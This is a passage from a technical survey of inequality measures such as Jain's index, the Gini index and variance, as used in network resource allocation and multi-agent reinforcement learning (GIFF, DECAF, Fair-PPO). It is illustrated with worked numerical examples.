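A limit on inequality can still forbid a gain that harms nobody. In one of Bin Sediq's examples, seven users share six links. Six of them each use a different link, and the seventh's traffic crosses all six. The first link carries 3 megabits per second and the others carry 1 each. If the operator insists on J = 1, the largest total it can reach is 3.5, with 0.5 for everyone. The first link then has 2 megabits per second idle, which only that link's own user could take. Giving that user the idle capacity would raise the total to 5.5 without hurting anyone, but J would fall to 0.56, so any minimum J above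 that rules it out. Any harmless gain over the optimum under a limit must break the limit, because an allocation that met the limit and helped someone without hurting anyone would have a larger total than the optimum.

### The best trade-off between total utility and J

In *Optimal Tradeoff Between Sum-Rate Efficiency and Jain's Fairness Index in Resource Allocation*, Sediq, Gohary and colleagues (2013) looked for all the allocations at which neither the total nor J can rise without the other falling. In the splitting problem, these are the splits from t = 0.2 to t = 1.

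One method fixes the total σ and finds the allocation with the highest Jain's index J. At a fixed total, J is highest when the sum of squares is smallest, and minimising that sum is a convex problem if the feasible set is convex. The solution is the feasible allocation closest, in Euclidean distance, to an equal division of σ. Repeating this for many values of σ traces the curve of the highest J at each total.

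This works only if lowering the total always allows a higher J until J reaches its maximum. Sediq and colleagues found three conditions that guarantee this. The feasible set must be convex, every feasible allocation must give each agent at least some common minimum utility (possibly zero), and giving every agent exactly that minimum must be feasible. These conditions suffice because moving in a straight line from any allocation towards the equal minimum never lowers J. Without the second and third conditions, the total and J can rise together. The thesis gives a convex set for two users in which the only equal allocation is (6, 6). Below a total of 12, raising the total also raises the highest achievable J, so there is no trade-off.

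Under the same conditions, a scheduler can instead minimise the sum of squares minus 2β times the total, where a larger β puts more weight on the total. This is the same as giving each agent a score of x − x²/(2β) and maximising the sum of the scores. An agent's score peaks at x = β, so any gain beyond β lowers it.

#### Why α-fair rules can miss the curve

With two agents, the α-fair choice always lies on the curve. Suppose another allocation had at least as high a total and at least as high a J, and was strictly higher on one of them. If we scale it down until the totals match, a higher J can only mean a transfer from the richer agent to the poorer, which raises the α-fair score for any α above 0. Scaling it back up can only raise its score. It would therefore score higher than the α-fair choice, which is impossible because the α-fair choice has the highest score. In the splitting problem,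 α = 1 gives t = 0.5, and t approaches 0.2 as α grows and 1 as α falls towards 0.

With more agents, an allocation with a higher J can't always be reached by a series of transfers, so the proof fails. Bin Sediq compares (8, 8, 90, 90) with (7, 14, 27, 86). The first has the higher total, 196 against 134, and the higher J, 0.59 against 0.54. At α = 2 the second scores higher, because raising one poor user from 8 to 14 outweighs the first allocation's larger rates at the top.

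Sediq and colleagues state that the loss in total utility from using an α-fair rule can be unbounded. Their proof multiplies both vectors by a constant, so the difference between the totals grows without limit. But the ratio of the totals stays at 196 to 134, so the larger is always 46 per cent above the smaller. The result therefore shows that a loss exists, but not that it is severe.

The rule fails in a stranger way in the seven-user network, where more emphasis on fairness can lower both the total and J. At α = 0 the rule maximises the total, which is 8 with a J of 0.65. As α grows without limit, the allocation approaches 2.5 for the first user and 0.5 for each of the others, with a total of 5.5 and a J of 0.56. At the same total of 5.5, J could be 0.89, but that allocation gives the seventh user only 0.14 instead of 0.5.

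#### What the gains consist of

The thesis measures the difference in a simulated radio cell with five blocks of capacity and four users, who can receive 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 kilobits per second on each block. The proportionally fair rule (α = 1) gives every user the same amount of radio time and produces a total of about 1.4 megabits per second and a J of 0.31. The best trade-off gives an 88 per cent higher total at the same J, or a 35 per cent higher J at the same total.

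These gains come from cutting off the weakest users. At a total of 1 megabit per second, the best trade-off gives the two strongest users 556 and 444 kilobits per second and the other two nothing, for a J of 0.49. The α-fair rule with the same total serves all four, though very unequally, and has a J of 0.32. The first allocation is clearly fairer by J, but someone who thinks every user should get some service will disagree. Comparing J values can't resolve that disagreement, because one of the two rules optimizes for J.

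A guaranteed minimum rate limits how much weak users lose. In a second example, with rates drawn from a simulation of a mobile network, the best trade-off gives a total 33 per cent higher than the α-fair rule at a J of 0.7. When the operator guarantees each user at least 50 kilobits per second, the gain is 21 per cent. These figures assume that users can share a block by taking turns. If each block must go to one user, the feasible set is no longer convex, and Bin Sediq had to search through every assignment.

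### Sharing a channel at random

Aloha is an early protocol for sharing a radio channel. It divides time into slots, and in each slot every user with data to send transmits with some probability. A transmission succeeds only if nobody else transmits in the same slot. Xie and Weber (2016), in *On the Aloha throughput-fairness tradeoff*, worked out how much throughput (the total rate of successful transmissions) users must give up for equality, assuming that every user always has data to send.

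A single user can transmit in every slot, which gives a throughput of 1. If n users transmit with equal probability, the highest throughput is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1). This is 0.5 for two users and 0.42 for four, and it approaches 0.37 as n grows. For two users, the highest possible Jain's index J at a throughput θ above 0.5 is θ²/(θ² + 2θ − 1). At θ = 0.6, the rates are 0.52 and 0.08 and J is 0.64.

For larger groups, Xie and Weber proved that the best transmission probabilities take at most two non-zero values. The rules then diverge on who gets which. To maximise J, some users stay silent, and at most one of the active users transmits less often than the rest. Under α-fairness with α of at least 1, everybody stays active, and one user transmits far more often than the others. With four users and a required throughput of 0.5, the results are:

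| Rule | Transmission probabilities | Rates | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) | 0.50 |
| α-fair, any α from 1 upwards | (0.58, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14) | (0.37, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.44 |

J squares the rates, so one dominant user costs more than two silent ones, whereas α-fairness at these values rules out silent users.

A limit on throughput or J can be more useful than a weight. For four users, the curve of best J against throughput runs from (0.42, 1) through (0.44, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25), and it lies below the straight line between its ends. A weighted sum of throughput and J is therefore always highest at one end, where either four users share the channel equally or one user holds it alone. A minimum on throughput or J can select the points in between.

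### Goods that cannot be divided

When goods are indivisible, allocations cannot be mixed and an equal split may be impossible. If two agents both value three items at 2, 3 and 4, the most equal split gives one agent 4 and the other 5, with a G of 0.056. Deciding whether a list of items can be split into two groups of equal value is the *partition problem*. It is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for all cases would also provide fast methods for thousands of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Finding the allocation with the lowest G is therefore NP-hard too.

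Endriss (2013), in *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains*, asks only whether an existing allocation can be improved. One kind of improvement redistributes goods between two agents, narrowing the gap between their utilities without lowering the sum. If each agent lists the value of every bundle it wants and can claim only one, a program can quickly look for such an improvement by checking every pair of bundles. If an agent's utility is the sum of its values for single items, there are far too many possible bundles to check. Endriss proves that no fast method exists for this case unless two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same, which few researchers expect. Deciding whether another allocation would raise the Lorenz curve, drawn with total utility rather than shares, is NP-complete even when agents list their bundles.

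Hard problems of moderate size are often solvable in practice, and Endriss writes this one as an *integer program*, in which variables equal to 0 or 1 record who gets which bundle and each agent's rank. The program maximises L₁ + L₂ + ... + Lₙ, where L_k is the combined utility of the k worst-off agents, subject to none of these sums falling below its current value. Endriss describes the result as the allocation with the lowest Gini index among those that meet this condition, which is true only if the candidates have the same total. Starting from (1, 2), the program ranks (2, 10), where the sums add up to 14, above (2, 2), where they add up to 6, although G is 0.33 for the first and 0 for the second. The program maximises a version of S(1 − λG), with λ = n/(n + 1). A designer who wants the lowest G can add the linear ceiling described above and lower it until no allocation satisfies it.

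Aleksandrov and colleagues show that minimising G can destroy almost all utility. In their example, two agents divide two items. The first agent values the items at 0.01 and 0.99, and the second values them at 1.99 and 0.01. Giving each agent the item it values more produces utilities of 0.99 and 1.99. Swapping the items gives each agent 0.01. A procedure that minimises G chooses the swap because it is perfectly equal, even though it keeps less than 1 per cent of the total utility. Replacing 0.01 with smaller values brings the loss arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

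The problem is easier when there are as many items as agents and each agent gets one item. Aleksandrov and colleagues take each utility value u in turn and check whether every agent can get an item worth exactly u to them. In the hire car example, this is possible for both u = 8 and u = 1. The check is fast, but it finds only perfectly equal allocations and doesn't cover cases where none exists.

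For larger problems, Aleksandrov and colleagues propose handing out the items one at a time, giving each to an agent that values it and whose gain leaves G lowest. They tested this rule on random problems with five agents and up to 100 items, against a similar rule that keeps envy as low as possible. With 100 items, G was almost 50 per cent lower under the Gini rule. But the envy rule reached about 70 per cent of the highest possible total value, twice as much as the Gini rule, and left the worst-off agent much better off. They suspect that the Gini rule tends to give items to agents who value them little, because a small gain disturbs equality less than a large one.

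Other researchers settle for approximate equality. An allocation is *equitable up to any good* if, whenever one agent has more utility than another, removing any single good from the better-off agent's bundle would leave that agent no better off than the other. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* shows that a rule called leximin always achieves this without violating the Pareto principle. Leximin makes the worst-off agent's utility as high as possible, then the second worst-off agent's, and so on. A weaker guarantee requires only that removing one suitable good would be enough, and an algorithm can provide it quickly as long as the agents' values are not very large numbers. Aleksandrov's later solo work also limits the inequality between each pair of agents. Some of its methods run in polynomial time, which he contrasts with the intractability of minimising G.

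With thousands of agents, even approximate central solutions can be impractical, so the agents may have to search for an allocation themselves. In *The Optimization Trilemma*, each household has a list of possible appliance schedules, each with its own level of discomfort. The households repeatedly revise their choices to lower a weighted sum of the cost to the power grid, the average discomfort and the inequality of discomfort. They track inequality by including the two running sums needed to compute J in the messages they already exchange about electricity demand.

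## Repeated allocation and learning agents

When agents share a resource repeatedly, their utilities add up, so an unequal split today can be part of an equal split over a month. Suppose two agents take turns on a machine that gives its user one unit of utility per day. Each day's utility vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and both Jain's index (J) and the Gini index (G) are 0.5. After two days the accumulated vector is (1, 1), which is equal. The average of the two daily values of J is still 0.5, so an analyst who wants to give credit for turn-taking has to add up the utilities before computing the index.

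Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings (2021), in *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention*, study agents that compete repeatedly for resources without communicating. In one example, two agents would each get 1 unit from the same resource and almost nothing from the only other one free, while a third agent gets 1 unit from a resource of its own. A fixed allocation that maximises the total gives (1, 1, 0) in every round, so G is 0.333. If the two rivals win the contested resource equally often, the average allocation is (0.5, 1, 0.5), which keeps the total at 2 but lowers G to 0.167.

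In synthetic tests by Danassis and colleagues, the learning agents' total was less than 2.5 per cent below the highest possible. G was 0.2 to 7 per cent lower than under the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the highest total. They describe their measure as the average fairness over 32 rounds. Averaging each round's G would not show the benefit of alternation, because in the example G is 0.333 in every round.

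### Expected and realised inequality

If a coin flip decides which of two agents gets 10 units, each agent expects 5, so J is 1 and the variance is 0 on the expected utilities. But the outcome is always (10, 0) or (0, 10), so the expected value of J is 0.5 and the expected variance is 25. Economists call inequality in expected utilities *ex ante* and inequality in outcomes *ex post*. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a study of where to place a shared facility, applies the same distinction to costs. Its ex-ante objective is the highest expected cost of any agent, and its ex-post objective is the expected cost of whichever agent turns out worst off.

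Researchers disagree about whether to optimise the welfare of expected returns or of realised outcomes. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favours realised outcomes. It compares two policies for a pair of agents. One gives them utilities of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always achieves a geometric mean of utilities slightly below 0.5. The random policy looks better when judged by the geometric mean of expected utilities, which is 0.5, although one agent gets nothing every time. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds instead that only the welfare of expected returns properly guarantees fair treatment.

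If J is computed on realised outcomes, the coin flip scores the same as giving all 10 units to the first agent, although the flip gives both agents a chance. If J is computed on expected utilities, the flip scores the same as splitting the units 5 and 5, although it leaves one agent with nothing. When a designer allocates an indivisible good only once, an equal chance is the only equality available, and J on expected utilities reflects it. When the good is divisible or the agents can take turns, there is a stronger case for using realised outcomes, because J then favours splitting the good or taking turns over a gamble.

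Repetition closes the gap between the two views for J but not for variance. After T independent flips, the mean utility is 5T and the expected variance is 25T. After 100 flips, the expected variance is 2,500, but J averages about 0.99 because the mean has grown to 500. Under strict alternation, the variance never exceeds 25. Under an unbiased random rule, a designer will therefore see inequality grow if they track the variance of accumulated totals and shrink if they track J.

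### Why an inequality index does not split into rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number it receives after each step. Standard methods maximise the expected sum of these rewards. If each reward is the utility produced in that step, the sum is total utility.

The inequality of accumulated allocations generally differs from the sum of the inequalities at each step. Suppose each of two steps gives one unit to one of two agents. The variance within each step is 0.25 whoever gets the unit, so the two steps add up to 0.5. The variance of the accumulated vector is 0 if the agents take turns and 1 if the same agent gets both units. No other fixed reward for each action would measure the change in inequality correctly, because giving a unit to the first agent reduces inequality when the accumulated vector is (0, 1) and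 increases it when the vector is (1, 0).

A designer can avoid the problem by letting the program observe the accumulated vector and rewarding it at each step for the improvement in the index. With variance, taking turns brings rewards of −0.25 and +0.25, and giving both units to one agent brings −0.25 and −0.75. The rewards sum to minus the final variance in each case. But learning programs usually discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking turns scores −0.025 instead of 0, so temporary inequality carries a small penalty.

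This works only for realised inequality. A program cannot calculate the inequality of expected utilities from a single run, because it depends on outcomes that did not happen as well as the one that did. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats its objective as one that per-step rewards cannot express.

### How much of the past to count

Remembering every agent's total creates a very large number of possible states. If four agents can each gain 0 or 1 unit per step, then after 100 steps each total has 101 possible values, and the four together have about 104 million combinations. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), also by Kumar and Yeoh, proves that this record must grow with time. Storing averages instead doesn't prevent this growth, because updating an average requires the number of steps so far,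 which also grows without limit.

The paper's solution is to multiply the old totals by a factor below 1 before adding each new gain. If the factor is 0.9 and no gain exceeds 1, no total can exceed 10. Shrinking the totals also keeps the Gini index G sensitive to late decisions. Without it, one extra unit for the first of two agents raises G by 0.5 when the totals are (0, 0), by 0.024 at (10, 10) and by 0.0025 at (100, 100).

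With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit received 50 steps ago counts for only 0.5% of its original value, so an agent that the system neglected long ago has almost no claim to compensation. The factor should also suit how often each agent receives a share. When two agents alternate, J on the discounted totals settles at 0.997 with a factor of 0.9, but at 0.9 with a factor of 0.5.

### GIFF step by step

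Kumar and Yeoh's General Incentives-based Framework for Fairness (GIFF) is a method for adding fairness to a system that has already learned to pursue utility. Each agent has an *action value* for each possible action, which estimates the long-run utility that action will bring the agent. A central program chooses one action per agent to maximize the sum of the action values within the available resources. GIFF adjusts the action values and needs no further training.

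Suppose driver A has accumulated 4 units and driver B has 1. A new trip is worth 3 to A and 2 to B, and waiting is worth nothing. The fairness function F is minus the variance, so it starts at −2.25.

1. GIFF takes the accumulated payoff vector, (4, 1).
2. It computes each action's *local fairness gain*, the change in F if only that agent's total changed, by its action value. Giving A the trip produces (7, 1), with a variance of 9 and a gain of −6.75. Giving it to B produces (4, 3), with a variance of 0.25 and a gain of 2.
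3. It works out what others would have gained. From each agent's local gain it subtracts the average gain if another agent had taken the trip, which leaves −8.75 for A and 8.75 for B. It multiplies the result by the difference between the trip's value and that of the agent's worst option, which gives −26.25 and 17.5.
4. It multiplies this correction by a weight δ and adds it to the local gain. The final score is (1 − β) times the action value plus β times this sum.

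| Weights | Score for A | Score for B | Who gets the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 3 | 2 | A |
| β = 0.1, δ = 0 | 2.025 | 2.000 | A |
| β = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | 1.763 | 2.175 | B |

The correction changes the decision here, and it matters even more when F is α-fairness or a generalised Gini function with positive weights. Any gain then raises F, so the local gain never gives a well-off agent a reason to step aside. The right weights depend on the unit of utility, as in any weighted sum of total utility and variance, but the dependence is stronger here because the correction is in cubed units.

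The method is fast because it considers one agent at a time. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs on the order of 500 evaluations of F, whereas checking every combination of actions would take almost 10 million.

### What the shortcut leaves out

Adding up local gains ignores the fact that several agents gain at once. For the variance, the size of the error is exact. Minus the variance equals μ² minus the average squared utility. An agent's gain y_i changes its own square by the same amount whether or not others gain, so the error comes only from μ², which is S²/n². If all agents gain together and Y is the sum of their gains, S² rises by 2SY + Y². If the gains count separately, the increases add up to 2SY + Σ y_i². Dividing the difference by n² gives what Kumar and Yeoh call the *slack*:

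(Y² − Σ y_i²)/n² = (2/n²) Σ y_i y_j, summed over all pairs i < j.

The slack cannot be negative if no agent loses, so the true improvement in fairness is at least as large as the sum of the local gains. This makes GIFF conservative, sometimes too conservative. Suppose four agents have equal totals and each can gain 1 unit. If all of them receive it, the variance does not change. But the local gain in fairness is −0.1875 for each agent, so the sum is −0.75, and the slack is (2/16) × 6 = 0.75. The correction for others is zero because the agents are identical, so if β is above 0.84, GIFF serves nobody instead of serving everybody equally.

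Kumar and Yeoh prove this lower bound for variance, α-fairness, generalised Gini functions and the utility of the worst-off agent. For α-fairness the sum is exact, because each agent has its own term. The theorem does not cover G or J, and the bound fails for both. Suppose two agents with 1 and 3 units gain 1 and 2 respectively. The first gain alone lowers G by 0.150 and the second alone raises it by 0.083, which add up to a fall of 0.067. Together they lower G by only 0.036. J rises by 0.045 when both agents gain, less than the 0.054 obtained by adding the separate changes.

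The theorem also assumes that an action value equals the immediate gain from the action, but learned action values estimate long-run utility and contain errors, as Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge. For any fairness function, including G and J, raising β in a given round never lowers the sum of local gains. For the functions with a lower bound, actual fairness is certain to rise if this sum increases by more than the largest possible slack before β was raised.

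### GIFF in three experiments

Kumar and Yeoh simulated ridesharing with 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan, using real requests made between 8 am and noon. They measured the variance of trips per driver and the variance of service rates among passengers grouped by origin and destination. GIFF achieved a better trade-off between variance and the overall service rate than *Simple Incentives*, an earlier method designed for ridesharing. A variant of Simple Incentives that kept only the positive incentives did slightly better for passengers, and GIFF with the same change matched it. At high fairness weights, however, the Simple Incentives variant left drivers more unequal than no fairness adjustment, while GIFF continued to reduce the variance.

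The second experiment used data on 13,940 households and estimates of how likely each was to become homeless again under each of four kinds of help, from emergency shelter to prevention. The program assigned households in 30-day batches, with places limited to the historical numbers. Kumar and Yeoh ran it 38 times, each time grouping the households by a different feature, such as race or family size. They calculated G from the groups' average probabilities of returning to homelessness.

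For 90 per cent of the groupings, GIFF could cut G by 60 per cent. A version of Simple Incentives adapted to the task was less reliable. In the worst tenth of the cases where it was not the best method, its reduction in G fell more than 40 percentage points short of the best. GIFF's absolute improvement depends on how unequal the groups were to begin with. For example, if two groups had rates of 20 and 25 per cent, G would be 0.056, and a 60 per cent cut would narrow the gap from five points to two. G measures inequality in failures here, and the same policies could rank differently on success rates. The lower bound does not apply, so the experiment is the only evidence for this result.

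In the third experiment, four agents share one job for 100 steps. Whoever holds the job earns one unit per step, and passing it on takes a step in which nobody earns. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100 units. Constant turn-taking produces 50 in total, shared equally. The best equal solution has three handovers, which leave 97 working steps. Each agent earns 24 units, for a total of 96.

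GIFF came close to this solution with α-fairness at a δ of about 0.1. With a generalised Gini function, the correction began to have a noticeable effect at a δ of about 0.3. Without the correction, the first agent would never leave. Kumar and Yeoh stress that GIFF found the solution without information about how long the task would last, but they chose β and δ by comparing results over complete runs, so the length of the task influenced the choice of weights.

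### Learning fairness during training

GIFF infers fairness from action values that agents learned for another purpose. In *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2026) instead let agents learn how their actions affect fairness in the long run. Their method, DECAF, rewards the change in F after every step. If F is minus the variance, each agent's reward is the reduction in its own squared distance from the mean, divided by n, so the agent needs only its own total and the average to compute it.

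A vector of zeros is perfectly equal, so the first unit that anyone receives makes the allocation less fair. A program that starts with every agent's total at zero can therefore learn to allocate nothing. Kumar and Yeoh avoid this by starting each run with small random totals, which shrink as the program discounts the past.

DECAF has three versions. *Joint optimisation* learns one value that combines utility and fairness, so a different β requires a new model. *Split optimisation* learns the two separately, so β can change after training. In one test, three split models trained at different weights were enough to approximate the whole range of trade-offs. *Fair-only optimisation* learns only fairness and adds it to an existing estimate of utility.

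Kumar and Yeoh tested these versions in five simulated environments against FEN, which switches between selfish and fair behaviour, and SOTO, which maximises a social welfare function. The table shows two of the environments, the shared job and Matthew. In Matthew, ten agents collect resources that make them larger and faster, so early winners tend to keep winning.

| Environment | Method | Total utility | Variance | Worst-off agent |
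|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared job | DECAF, split | 95.8 | 2.5 | 22.2 |
| Shared job | FEN | 99.9 | 1,840 | 0 |
| Shared job | SOTO, generalised Gini | 90.9 | 422 | 10.6 |
| Matthew | DECAF, joint | 140.0 | 27.0 | 3.6 |
| Matthew | DECAF, split | 108.1 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Matthew | DECAF, fair-only | 85.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Matthew | SOTO, generalised Gini | 43.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

DECAF's advantage over FEN and SOTO is partly due to the setting. FEN and SOTO assume that agents act independently, so Kumar and Yeoh had to adapt them to a central allocator. In the simplest environment, where a biased decision-maker gives one resource per step to one of five agents, the older methods did about as well as DECAF.

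In Matthew, variance and Jain's index rank SOTO and joint DECAF differently. SOTO has the lower variance, 3.3 against 27.0, but its agents average 4.3 units, compared with 14 under joint DECAF. Jain's index, calculated from the reported averages, is about 0.85 for SOTO and 0.88 for joint DECAF, so by that measure joint DECAF is fairer. The worst-off agent also has more under joint DECAF.

### Equal groups and equal agents

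Some methods try to equalise groups instead of individuals. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, modify PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that improves a program's behaviour in small steps. Their version, Fair-PPO, penalises the gap between two groups' average rewards. The penalty has one part for rewards already received and another for rewards the program predicts.

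One test of Fair-PPO used a game where agents gather berries and half of them can move only every other turn. Fair-PPO narrowed the gap between slow and fast agents without worsening G for the whole population, but it lowered overall rewards. FEN had the smallest gap between the groups, but also the worst G and the lowest rewards.

Such a result is possible because equal group averages can hide inequality inside the groups. If one group has (0, 6) and the other (3, 3), both average 3, but G for all four agents is 0.375. If the groups have (2, 2) and (4, 4), the averages differ by 2, but G is only 0.167. A designer who cares about inequality between groups and among individual agents has to measure both.

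Like variance, the group gap can shrink because patients receive less, since it is a difference in rewards and not a ratio. In a simulated hospital, ordinary PPO treated about 106 patients a day, with a gap of 6.8 between patients with and without impaired mobility. The fairest version of Fair-PPO in the main comparison reduced the gap to 5.3 but treated only 69 patients. SOTO treated 240 with a gap of 9.1.

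### Equalising distances travelled

*Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Aloor, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) includes a fairness measure in the reward used to train simulated vehicles to reach separate goals while travelling similar distances. The measure, F, is the reciprocal of the coefficient of variation (CV), or μ/σ, with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid division by zero. F ranks allocations in the same order as Jain's index J, since J equals F²/(1 + F²) when F is 1/CV, but F has no upper limit. The reward therefore uses λ tanh(F − τ₀), which levels off as F grows, where λ and τ₀ are constants. Vehicles also received rewards for approaching and reaching their goals, and a penalty for collisions.

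During training, a central procedure assigned goals to minimise the longest distance. After training, the vehicles chose their own goals from local observations. Models trained with three vehicles also worked with up to ten. The fair model improved F by about 21 per cent over a model trained on assignments that minimised total distance, but increased total distance by about 7 per cent.

One example with three vehicles shows the size of the effect on J and a pitfall:

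| Training | F | J | Total distance | Vehicles reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest total distance | 3.45 | 0.92 | 9.36 | 100% |
| Fair assignment and fairness reward | 6.14 | 0.97 | 9.82 | 100% |
| Random assignment | 6.50 | 0.98 | 10.81 | 67% |

Random assignment has the highest F, even though one vehicle never arrived, because F depends only on distances. A vehicle with a short route could also raise F by taking a detour. If the distances are 4 and 6, for example, a detour of two units by the first vehicle makes them equal but helps nobody. The other rewards have to prevent such detours.

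### Who is disadvantaged

An index gives the same score whichever agent is worst off. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (AAMAS 2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues objected that such scores hide who bears the inequality and whether it falls on many agents or a few. They constructed four allocations with nearly the same G, J and CV. In some, many agents deviate slightly from the mean, while in others a few deviate a lot.

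One approach sets a tolerance band around the mean and records how far each agent falls outside it. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, the band for (1, 2, 6) runs from 2.4 to 3.6, and the agents' excesses are 1.4, 0.4 and 2.4. The *minimum reallocation of excess* (MRE) is half the sum of the distances between these excesses and their average. Here the average is 1.4, so the MRE is 1. During training, a penalty on MRE grows when MRE exceeds a set budget and shrinks when MRE is below it.

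In a test with four agents sharing one server, adding this penalty to a learning method called COMA lowered the average MRE from 17.6 to 10.5 and raised the worst-off agent's share from zero to 3 per cent, while server use fell only from 98 to 95 per cent. With SOTO, MRE also fell, but the worst-off agent still got nothing. Across both test environments, Nguyen and colleagues report reductions in MRE of about 20 to 60 per cent with little or no loss of total reward.

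The list of excesses shows which agents are outside the band, but MRE is 1 for both (6, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 6), so it is as anonymous as G. Unlike G, MRE violates the transfer principle under Nguyen and colleagues' definition of excess, although they state that it obeys the principle. In (0, 0, 6, 6) every agent is 3 units from the mean, so all the excesses are equal and MRE is 0, its best value. Moving one unit from the last agent to the first gives (1, 0, 6, 5) and raises MRE to 1.

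The server experiment also supports keeping a single conventional score. Nguyen and colleagues compared eleven methods, including a random one. CV and MRE rank all eleven in the same order, so a designer using CV would have reached the same conclusions about which methods were fairer.

The measures are anonymous by design, so they don't depend on which agent receives which amount. Much of the worry about this concerns an agent that loses repeatedly, and applying the measures to accumulated totals addresses that. Suppose one of four agents wins everything in each of four rounds. Jain's index J is 0.25 in every round. On the accumulated totals, it stays at 0.25 if the same agent always wins but reaches 1 if each agent wins once.

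An accumulated index still does not identify the agent that needs help, or show that all the worst-off agents are slow movers. An operator can identify that agent from the utility vector, but needs to know each agent's group to see that the worst-off are all slow movers. Fair-PPO also requires this group information.
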